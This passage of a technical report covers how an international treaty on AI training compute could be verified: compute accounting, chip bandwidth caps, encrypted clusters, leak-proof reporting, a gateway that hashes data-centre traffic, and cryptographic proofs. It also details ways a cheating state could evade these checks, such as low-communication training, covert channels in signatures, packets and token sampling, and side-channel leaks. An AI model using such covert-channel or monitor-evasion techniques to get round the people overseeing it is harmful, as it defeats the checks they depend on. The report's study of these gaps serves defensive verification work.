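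Developers can also combine models that they or others trained separately. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10²⁵ operations each, joined into one system that sends each input to the most suitable parts. To keep the rule practical, they would count only the largest model, giving 10²⁵, though they acknowledge that this could hide computation. Under a treaty with a hard ceiling, it would be better to add up all the distinct work, giving 10²⁶. That could overstate what the combined system can do, since joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, and some honest combinations would fail the compliance check.

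**Post-training.** After the main run, developers continue training a model to make it follow instructions or solve problems better. Some of these methods use most of their computation to generate attempts for the model to learn from. Erben and colleagues give an older example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from it took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only changes to the weights would miss more than 99% of the work, so Erben and colleagues would also count computation that creates training material specific to the model's current state.

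Other methods use too few operations for any operation count to catch. One stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training. It raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly strengthen particular abilities. The strictest treaty proposal, as Rahman describes it, would limit fine-tuning separately, to 10²³ operations, which is 200 times what the Tülu stage used. A limit low enough to stop that stage would also stop a great deal of harmless customisation, so a treaty meant to control particular abilities would have to require tests of the finished model.

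Counting every operation would be the simplest way to extend a training ceiling to inference, but 10,000 H100s serving customers at half speed would use up 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference, 15 of which already had commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

Baker and colleagues suggest verifying that the use of all known large data centres is accounted for, and separately that nobody has hidden ones. The accounts would then include the pieces of a split run, whichever companies ran them, along with any large-scale inference. Honest operators would have to declare far more of their work than under a rule about training alone. The proposal also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At half speed, 3,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in three months,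 so the proposal suits a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations but could miss runs well above a ceiling of 10²⁴.

Erben and colleagues add a check that doesn't depend on how a developer divided the work. Test scores tend to rise with training compute, so a regulator could investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But a better algorithm would produce the same discrepancy as a hidden run, so the most inventive honest developers would attract the most suspicion and might have to reveal their methods to clear themselves.

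## Limiting cluster size with chip authentication and bandwidth caps

Adding up the pieces of a split training run requires records from every site. Another approach is to limit how chips connect, so that they can't work together on a large run. Thousands of chips can train one model quickly only if they exchange data constantly. If a verifier knows that the chips can't do this, what each one is calculating matters less.

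Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries each second) or latency (its delay) in five of the eight proposals they compared. According to Ansari, the revoked US executive order made cloud providers report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and had networks faster than 100 gigabits a second.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

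Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the idea of a fixed set in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. Each chip is authorised in advance to connect to the others in its pod. A root of trust in the hardware protects this arrangement, and the chips disable themselves if they detect an extra chip or altered firmware.

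Securely replacing a broken chip in a pod is still an open problem. At the hardware failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a 128-chip pod would have a failure about every 16 days.

The same paper describes a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and communicates with only a limited number of chips. A regulator or other trusted authority can change that limit, so the same chips could serve customers in small groups and later join an approved training run. But an attacker might try to forge the instruction that raises the cap.

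Either design needs a component that can enforce the limit. Cluster management software can monitor the whole network, but the operator may be able to tamper with it. A network card or switch is harder to alter but can monitor only the devices directly connected to it. Encryption avoids this problem because a chip outside the group can't use the data without the key.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

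Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure of this kind for flexHEG devices.

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists the devices that will send data to one another.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph to find the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
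4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its private key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The third step determines how much the procedure controls. An outside authority could refuse a connection or limit its speed and duration, but it would also learn the layout of every cluster before work began. With stored tables, the devices need no outside permission. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table of keys, so that others can compare the tables.

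Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A cluster of 10,000 devices that all communicate needs 10,000 keys this way, compared with about 50 million if every pair had its own. But because every recipient holds the sender's key, an attacker who breaks into one device can read the transmissions of every device that sends to it and forge messages from those devices. In the 10,000-device example, that would expose the whole cluster's traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys, which recipients don't have. This would reveal forgeries but wouldn't prevent eavesdropping.

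Under a treaty, the prover could be the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices could pass averaged training results from one pod to another, so the prover wouldn't have to compromise every chip. Random inspections would probably miss so few devices. If four out of 10,000 were compromised, inspectors who opened 30 would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

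### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne's figures for the cost of encryption come from a calculation for AES-GCM, a standard method that both encrypts data and reveals any alteration. They assume about 50 operations per byte for encryption and half as many again for the check against alteration, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is

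share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's report misprints the PCIe bandwidth in its calculation as 3,000 GB/s, which is the memory bandwidth and would give 11%. Their result of 0.5% is correct for the 128 GB/s they give elsewhere.

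To limit the size of a cluster, the device needs to encrypt only the traffic between chips, not the traffic between a chip and its own memory. Encrypting NVLink and PCIe traffic adds about 3.9% overhead in total. The overhead in practice may be higher, since Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% performance loss when training on Blackwell chips with encrypted links. If the interlock can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of the traffic, which adds much less overhead but gives only partial protection.

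### Gradients and tokens

In a large training run, many groups of chips usually hold copies of the same model and process different text. Each group calculates gradients, which are numbers for adjusting each weight, and the groups then average them. A model with 10¹² weights has 10¹² gradients, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Sending them takes 20 seconds at 100 GB/s and 33 minutes at 1 GB/s. If the calculation itself takes ten seconds, chips that wait for the slower link are idle more than 99% of the time.

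Most inference needs far less communication between groups than training does. A group receives a prompt and sends back an answer without needing data from other groups, and each token in the prompt and answer takes only about two bytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares training and inference for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, running on pods of 128 H100s. Training requires each pod to send and receive about 131 GB of gradients a second, while inference requires at most about 85 KB of tokens a second, or about 1.5 million times less.

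The report suggests a cap of 125 KB/s (one megabit a second) in each direction between pods, mainly as an illustration. Inspectors would check the cables and special network switches, and cameras would monitor for changes between visits. The verifier only needs to know how much data the links can carry, so the data can stay encrypted and the prover doesn't have to share its code, weights or data. Network taps would let the verifier check the data against the declared work, but Baker and colleagues list that check among the unsolved research problems.

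At 125 KB/s, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposed fix is a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use this window to combine separately trained copies of a model, but training for 48 hours at Llama's pace would put nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than in published methods. The verifier could prevent this by allowing high speed only into the pod, since loading a model requires data to flow only one way, while training across pods needs it to flow both ways.

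### A prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this difference on two connected servers, each with two Nvidia A100s. They wrote a small program that recorded network traffic every 15 seconds.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Answering text questions | about 10 KB/s |
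| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | below 1 MB/s |

Researchers set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. They then trained a model on two servers using DiLoCo, a method that lets each server work alone between exchanges of results, in this case for 500 steps at a time. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced spikes of 150–200 MB/s, which the alarms caught easily.

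The test is encouraging but easy for the verifier, because this version of DiLoCo sent its data in large bursts, without any measures to stay below the cap. The limits also fit some honest work poorly. An image service that sustained its 700 KB/s peak would run at more than five times the 125 KB/s cap and set off the second alarm by sending about 2.5 GB in an hour. Caps would therefore have to depend on the declared work, which gives a cheating prover a reason to declare image generation.

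Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor is trivial to spoof because it runs as software on the prover's own machines. A hard limit in the network equipment would be stronger than an alarm. They cite a separate prototype by Amodo that uses programmable network cards to limit a server tray's bandwidth.

### Training with little communication

Training methods such as DiLoCo are the main threat to bandwidth caps. Each group of chips updates its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups average their changes and continue from the result. Communicating every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo (2025), exchanges the model in fragments at different times, which also removes the spikes in traffic.

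Learners can also compress their changes before sending them. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72.7 billion weights. It compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the strictest proposed ceiling.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method in which learners don't wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent faults, 16 learners kept 86% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40% when all the chips worked as one group. That gain gives honest developers a commercial reason to improve methods that also weaken a bandwidth cap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide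 to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, with links of 2–5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre.

Those links were still 2,000 to 5,000 times as fast as the suggested 125 KB/s cap. The table applies Covenant-72B's compression to the earlier example of a model with 10¹² weights. The last column shows how many ten-second steps fit into the time one compressed transfer takes.

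| Link speed | Uncompressed transfer | Compressed 146-fold | Steps during the compressed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 20 seconds | 0.14 seconds | less than 1 |
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes | 14 seconds | about 1 |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 3.8 hours | about 1,400 |
| 125 KB/s | 185 days | 30 hours | about 11,000 |

A cap of 1 GB/s would therefore be nearly useless against these methods. At the lower speeds, learners would have to train alone for a long time between exchanges or wait for the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a small model that trained well with 500 steps between exchanges, and a larger one that did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps and worse still with 500. If 500 steps is the practical limit, a cap of 1 MB/s would slow the trillion-weight run only about threefold, while 125 KB/s would slow it about 22-fold. The lower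 cap would remain effective through much more improvement in the methods, but neither cap is sure to work permanently.

The prover could instead split the model itself, with each pod holding some of its layers and passing intermediate results to the next. These results are much smaller than a full set of gradients but much larger than tokens. The same report finds that the 125 KB/s cap would limit an enormous model spread over 128 pods to 12.5 tokens a second. Even if the method became 100 times as efficient, it would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

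Researchers disagree about how long bandwidth limits will remain useful. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the largest conventional runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects fixed sets to bring modest near-term benefits that may shrink rapidly, and proposes using them only alongside methods that track total computation. Rahman thinks that limiting AI sites' internet connections would probably fail. That conclusion concerns chips outside any inspected facility, on connections about 100 times as fast as the 125 KB/s cap, so it doesn't rule out much tighter limits inside a monitored data centre.

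### What a cap enforces

A bandwidth cap between pods limits how quickly a prover can put computation into a single model. It doesn't stop training inside a pod, so the treaty's ceiling determines how large the pods can safely be. The table shows how long one pod of H100s would take at peak speed.

| Chips in the pod | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 years | 317 years |
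| 128 | 90 days | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |

Pods of 128 chips would work well for a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, as long as the links between pods stayed slow. The verifier would only need to confirm that the pods were connected as agreed, without a counter or classifier. Under the strictest ceiling, 10²⁴ operations, the same pod could finish a forbidden run in three months. Making that run take three years would require pods of about ten H100s, which have 800 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB in 16-bit form, so a pod that small couldn't hold it without reducing its precision.

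Large models also run more efficiently when more chips share the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that about 128 chips may be enough for efficient inference, but inference systems are growing. GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* reports that a company has announced a design that would connect thousands of accelerators for inference. The company argues that slow links leave GPUs idle. If developers came to depend on pods of that size, a treaty that allowed them would also allow substantial training inside each one. The verifier would then need an operation counter or a workload classifier after all.

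Some kinds of training already need little communication. Pods can generate the answers for reinforcement learning separately, and LoRA updates are much smaller than full gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would stop either method. Generating synthetic data is ordinary inference, so any cap that permits inference would allow it. A bandwidth cap therefore suits a treaty covering large pretraining runs better than one covering every operation that contributes to a model.

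The limit is also easy to reverse if it consists only of cables and switches, because a state that left the treaty could install faster equipment and start a large run soon afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a system would take less than two years to develop, partly because it can use existing chips. A fixed set built into the chips would be harder to undo but would require replacing the chips already in use. The report also recommends shielding each pod against hidden radio transmitters, because a link of 500 megabits a second, similar to a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run.

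## Stopping leaks through the timing and pattern of verdicts

Verdicts have to leave the prover's building to be useful, and they leak some information when they do. A rival state could use the pattern of thousands of verdicts a day to work out when a training run starts, how large it is and how often the chips break.

### What one bit can reveal

The information in a message depends on how hard it was to predict. If a verdict is a pass with probability p, it carries on average

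H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is one full bit. At p = 0.999 it is only about 0.011 bits, because the verifier would almost always have guessed the answer.

Suppose 10,000 chips each report every hour, which makes 240,000 verdicts a day. At the normal failure rate, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits, so a hidden function in the device could send up to about 340 bytes a day by choosing which verdicts failed. That is enough for ten 256-bit encryption keys. If the function ignored the normal failure rate, it could send up to one bit per verdict, or 30 KB a day, which is roughly 5,000 words of plain text. Half the verdicts would then be fails, and both sides would notice. Stealing a model this way is impractical, since even at 30 KB a day a terabyte of weights would take about 90,000 years.

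The timing of a verdict also carries information. If a device can send its hourly verdict at any second of the hour, its choice among 3,600 seconds can carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits, which is a thousand times as much as the result itself.

Even an honest device leaks if its reports follow the work. Suppose that 6,000 of the chips start reporting at two o'clock one afternoon and stop together 40 days later. If the verifier assumes that they ran at half their peak speed, the run took

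6,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 40 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The verifier now knows roughly how large the prover's next model is and when its training ended. It can also see hardware faults, because one broken chip usually interrupts a whole synchronised run. Based on Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, this run would have about three a day. If a treaty required a new attestation after every interruption, the verifier would have a complete record of the interruptions.

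### Hidden messages in signatures

The signature on a verdict is much longer than the verdict, and many signature methods use a random number that the signer picks. A device could pick that number to encode a message, and the signature would still be valid.

This problem first came up in arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed signed messages that the Americans couldn't forge. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that such signatures could contain undetectable extra bits. Ten bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000. ScienceBlogs (2018) describes the plan as a sealed unit in each silo with a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The United States never used it,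 reportedly because of the cost, and some details are uncertain.

At first these hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred. At 200 bits per signature, a day's 240,000 hourly verdicts could carry 6 MB, or 200 times as much data as the verdicts themselves.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a way to stop signers from hiding information in signatures, with treaty verification in mind. The host country acts as an active warden, which changes messages slightly as it passes them on to destroy anything hidden. The signer and the warden also choose the signature's random number together. The signer commits to one number, the warden replies with another, and the signature has to use their product, so the signer can't control the result. The signer can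 still leak one bit by misbehaving so that the warden has to stop the message, but the warden sees that this has happened. Some newer signature methods avoid the problem by allowing only one valid signature for each message.

### Choosing a reporting schedule

The parties can reduce the remaining leaks by changing when the devices report and what each report covers. Each delay in the table is the longest time between a violation and the verifier receiving a fail.

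| Schedule | What the verifier still learns | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip reports at a fixed time each hour, busy or idle | which devices have stopped working | 1 hour |
| The facility sends one combined verdict each hour | whether too many chips failed at once | 1 hour |
| The facility sends one combined verdict a day, 30 days late | the same, a month later | 31 days |
| Devices stay silent unless they detect a violation | almost nothing | minutes, or forever if the prover blocks the alarm |

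Sending verdicts on a fixed schedule hides when work starts and stops, because idle chips send the same message as busy ones. The reporting device needs its own power supply, or it will stop reporting whenever the operator switches off the accelerator.

A combined verdict also hides individual chips' results, and it cuts the number of signatures from 240,000 a day to 24. The flexHEG design would allow this, since Petrie and Aarne want the devices to compute joint results for many accelerators. But the combined verdict can't require every chip to pass. If each chip passes 99.9% of the time, all 10,000 will pass in the same hour only about once in 22,000 hours. The rule might instead allow up to 30 failures. An honest facility would exceed that limit less than once in a thousand years if the faults were independent, but a dishonest one could use the allowance to hide cheating on up to 30 chips.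 At peak speed, 30 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed ceiling.

A delayed verdict leaks the same amount of information, but the information is less useful, since a rival gains little from learning that a training run began a month ago. However, the delay also postpones any warning of a violation. In 31 days, 10,000 H100s at peak speed can perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about a quarter of a 10²⁶ ceiling but 27 times a 10²⁴ ceiling.

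Sending no verdict when a check passes leaks the least. This would suit the original flexHEG proposal, in which the devices enforce the rules themselves. In a system that only verifies, silence is dangerous because the verifier can't distinguish a compliant data centre from one where the prover has cut the cable.

For a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, the best compromise is probably one combined verdict a day, sent at a fixed time in a message of fixed length. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform less than 1% of that ceiling in a day. Under a 10²⁴ ceiling, the same cluster could nearly reach the limit in a day, so the verdicts would have to come hourly.

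Every schedule also has to handle faults. In one design, separate computers belonging to the two sides must agree before a verdict goes out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, points out that the verifier's computer could be rigged to give a wrong answer. No verdict would then go out, and the verifier would learn one bit from its absence. The timing of the fault can convey more. A single deliberate fault in a month of hourly verdicts can fall in any of 720 hours, so it can convey about 9.5 bits, and ten faults can convey about 73. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if a device exceeds it.

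### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device to hash all traffic in and out of a data centre. The device has to stop the prover from hiding the results of forbidden work in permitted traffic, and stop the verifier from using the stream of hashes to extract the prover's secrets.

The design assumes a data centre that serves a language model to outside customers. Requests arrive encrypted, and equipment near the entrance decrypts them. The gateway sits between this equipment and the internal network, so it handles readable text. Answers pass through it on their way out. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the prover keeps the keys for later checks.

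Networks send data in packets, each with a header containing addresses and control numbers. The sender can choose some of these numbers freely, so they can carry a message. For example, a customer can send one bit by choosing whether to connect from port 5000 or port 5001, which adds up to about 10 MB a day at 1,000 requests a second. The gateway contains an active warden that overwrites all the freely chosen numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right customer.

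The warden can't use predictable values for these fields, because attackers could guess them and hijack connections. But whoever supplied random numbers could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them with a joint coin flip. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, with a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait. However, whichever side reveals last can work out the result first and fake a breakdown if it dislikes the result. The parties would have to count such breakdowns against the fault budget.

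The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond window has room for about 625,000 small packets, so a sender could still encode 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets, and much more by varying the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the order and the number of packets from each connection in each window. The sender could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

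The gateway uses passive optical splitters so that it does not need a processor that both sides trust. The simplest kind is two fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope. A hash reaches the verifier in four steps.

1. The verifier's processor hashes a group of packets and sends the hash out on a dedicated fibre.
2. A splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy, and the prover checks that it matches the traffic.
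3. The prover's equipment receives the hash and sends it on with a fresh light signal at a set time, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light.
4. A second splitter gives the verifier's processor a copy of the new signal, so that it can check that the prover hasn't changed the hash.

Cankaya's working paper uses the same steps for the final results of an audit, so they would also suit verdicts.

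The hashes could reveal short messages. Language models often send their answers one token at a time, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If the gateway hashed each token's packet separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try every sequence of three tokens within a month. In sensible text, where perhaps 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next, it could try sequences of nearly seven tokens in that time. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

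### Opening hashes on challenge

The prover stores all the traffic. At any later time the verifier can choose a hash, and the prover must supply the data behind it to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and reruns the declared work. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 3,200 challenges and 0.1% of the records false, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so auditing a huge data centre takes no more challenges than auditing a small one.

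| Challenges | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | over 99.99% | 96% | 27% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3 ÷ f challenges to have 95% confidence of catching a prover who falsifies a fraction f of the records. Challenges accumulate across regular audits, so a verifier who makes 3,200 a day will have made 32,000 after ten days, which is enough to expose a prover who steadily falsifies 0.01% of the records.

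The formula assumes that the verifier picks records at random and that the facility recognises every false record it opens. It covers only records of traffic. A forbidden training run that sends nothing out of the building produces no records, so challenges cannot detect it. The gateway is meant to stop the prover from getting the results of such a run out. Rerunning enough declared work could also show that the chips had no time left for anything else, but this requires a separate account of how busy they were.

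Storing the output is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. A year of output would fill about 1,260 petabytes and need roughly €22.5 million of hard drives. They estimate this at less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and compression would reduce it a lot.

### What still gets through

A warden often can't remove a hidden channel and can only make it smaller. Anderson explains in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that this happens when the hidden message is closely bound up with the visible one. A language model's answers are an example, because models usually pick each token partly at random, and a prover could steer those choices to spell out a message.

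Rerunning the work with the same random choices would expose most of this leakage, but chips round numbers slightly differently between runs, so the verifier has to tolerate the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room to leak about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is by far the largest gap in the design, and they would close it by making the prover log everything that affects the rounding, such as how many requests the chips processed together, so that the facility can reproduce each answer exactly. They cite DeepSeek's 2026 release of software for repeatable inference as evidence that this can work at scale.

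The prover could also send messages out through hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day. If the prover staged that many and chose where each one cut off an answer, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a day. That is too little to steal a model but enough for a sentence of about 25 words. A hidden project could therefore get its result past the gateway if the result fitted into a sentence, so Cankaya and colleagues want separate checks on what the chips are doing. They also suggest that the warden could insert fake failures, which would obscure the prover's signal but make the service slightly worse for customers.

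The gateway does not restrict hidden messages coming into the data centre, because customers can write whatever they like.

### The building around it

The gateway doesn't judge whether any workload is legal. Guards, cameras and inspectors have to make sure that no signal bypasses it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the ways a signal could do so. In one experiment, researchers used the radio emissions of ordinary computer memory to send 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Signals can also travel along power cables, through cooling water as sound or electricity, or down an optical fibre thinner than a millimetre.

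The survey recommends limiting these channels to a few kilobits a second instead of trying to eliminate them. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak. The limit on any channel is

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

where C is the number of bits a second, B the width of the frequency band, and S and N the strengths of the signal and the noise. To keep a one-gigahertz radio band below one kilobit a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Metal enclosures would weaken the signal and jammers would add noise. The estimated price of the equipment is $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of Nvidia chips, or about 0.1–0.5% of what the racks cost. This doesn't include guards, or the racks that inspectors would take apart. The figures come from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the complete set of defences.

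A leak of a few kilobits a second is tolerable from the prover's own servers. But the facility that opens the challenged records holds both the verifier's computers and the prover's secrets, and Cankaya warns in a working paper that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. He would protect that facility much more strictly, which is easier because it might fill only three server racks.

Nobody has reported building a Secure Gateway Device. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, but they estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, over 8,000 times as much. The individual parts are further along. Stock exchanges already use network taps to keep exact records of trades, and Germany's Deutsche Börse has installed 60 of them. The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network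 switch, which might not satisfy a rival state worried about hidden functions. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also leaves open whether the fast links between AI servers would need amplifiers after a splitter divides their light. Taps on those links would help to catch hidden work inside the building, but in November 2026 *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reported that no published design commits to data as it passes between chips.

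## Cryptographic proofs compared with trusted hardware

When a verifier challenges a hash, the prover has to open secret data in a facility that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof could remove much of the need for that trust, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs were far too slow for large AI models until recently. In November 2026, researchers released a system that can prove outputs of a model with 400 billion weights, though it uses roughly 70 to 90 times as much computing as running the model. Protected hardware adds far less computing, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

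### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early four-step scheme for committing to AI training and checking it later.

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The prover stores the copy, and the chip keeps its hash.
2. The prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
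3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the prover produces a matching transcript. The two sides check together, without exposing the contents, that this training would have led to those weights.

The random timing stops the prover from swapping in false weights just before a snapshot. The weights serve as a fingerprint because the data and settings determine them almost exactly. Even at one bit per weight, one chip's share could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values. Shavit thinks it is plausible, though unproven, that nobody could invent a second believable training history that ends in the same weights.

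Shavit relies on inspections because a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could see. The inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so they can work from a sample:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) × M ÷ T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect every M days, and p is the desired chance of catching the run. The prover owns C chips, each performing a operations per day, and spreads H forbidden operations over T days. Each chip takes f snapshots per day. The quantity q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot.

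The table applies the formula to a prover with 100,000 H100s and a year-long run, using Shavit's assumptions of monthly inspections, one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection.

| Ceiling | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 7,600 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 760 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,170 | 75 |

Only snapshots taken after a run passes the ceiling count as evidence, so these figures apply to runs that reach twice the ceiling. For a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many frontier chips as that estimate covered.

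The fourth step is the hard part. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, and small rounding differences between chips would prevent an exact match. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't reliably distinguish from training, so Shavit would have to exempt some chips.

Later designs developed different parts of this scheme. The flexHEG proposal moves the logging from the accelerator's firmware to a guarantee processor. The Secure Gateway Device hashes traffic at the edge of the building and relies on re-running random samples. In 2023 Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for checking large training runs. The proofs have since improved greatly, mostly for inference.

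### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A proof of inference establishes that a particular model turned a particular prompt into a particular answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the prover didn't choose. F is the exact procedure for running the model. The prover makes the proof as follows.

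1. The prover replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so that every rounding has one correct result.
2. It publishes a hash commitment to the weights.
3. It runs the model and commits to the trace, the list of all intermediate results.
4. It writes each step as an equation that the trace must satisfy. For functions that are awkward to express this way, it shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.
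5. It combines the equations into a few very long sums and proves the totals.

The last step uses a method from 1992 called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they total 17. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives those four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
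2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, so the next total must be g(4) = 12. The prover sends h(y) = 14y − 1, which is f(4, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 69. The prover then uses its commitment to show that f(4, 5) is also 69.

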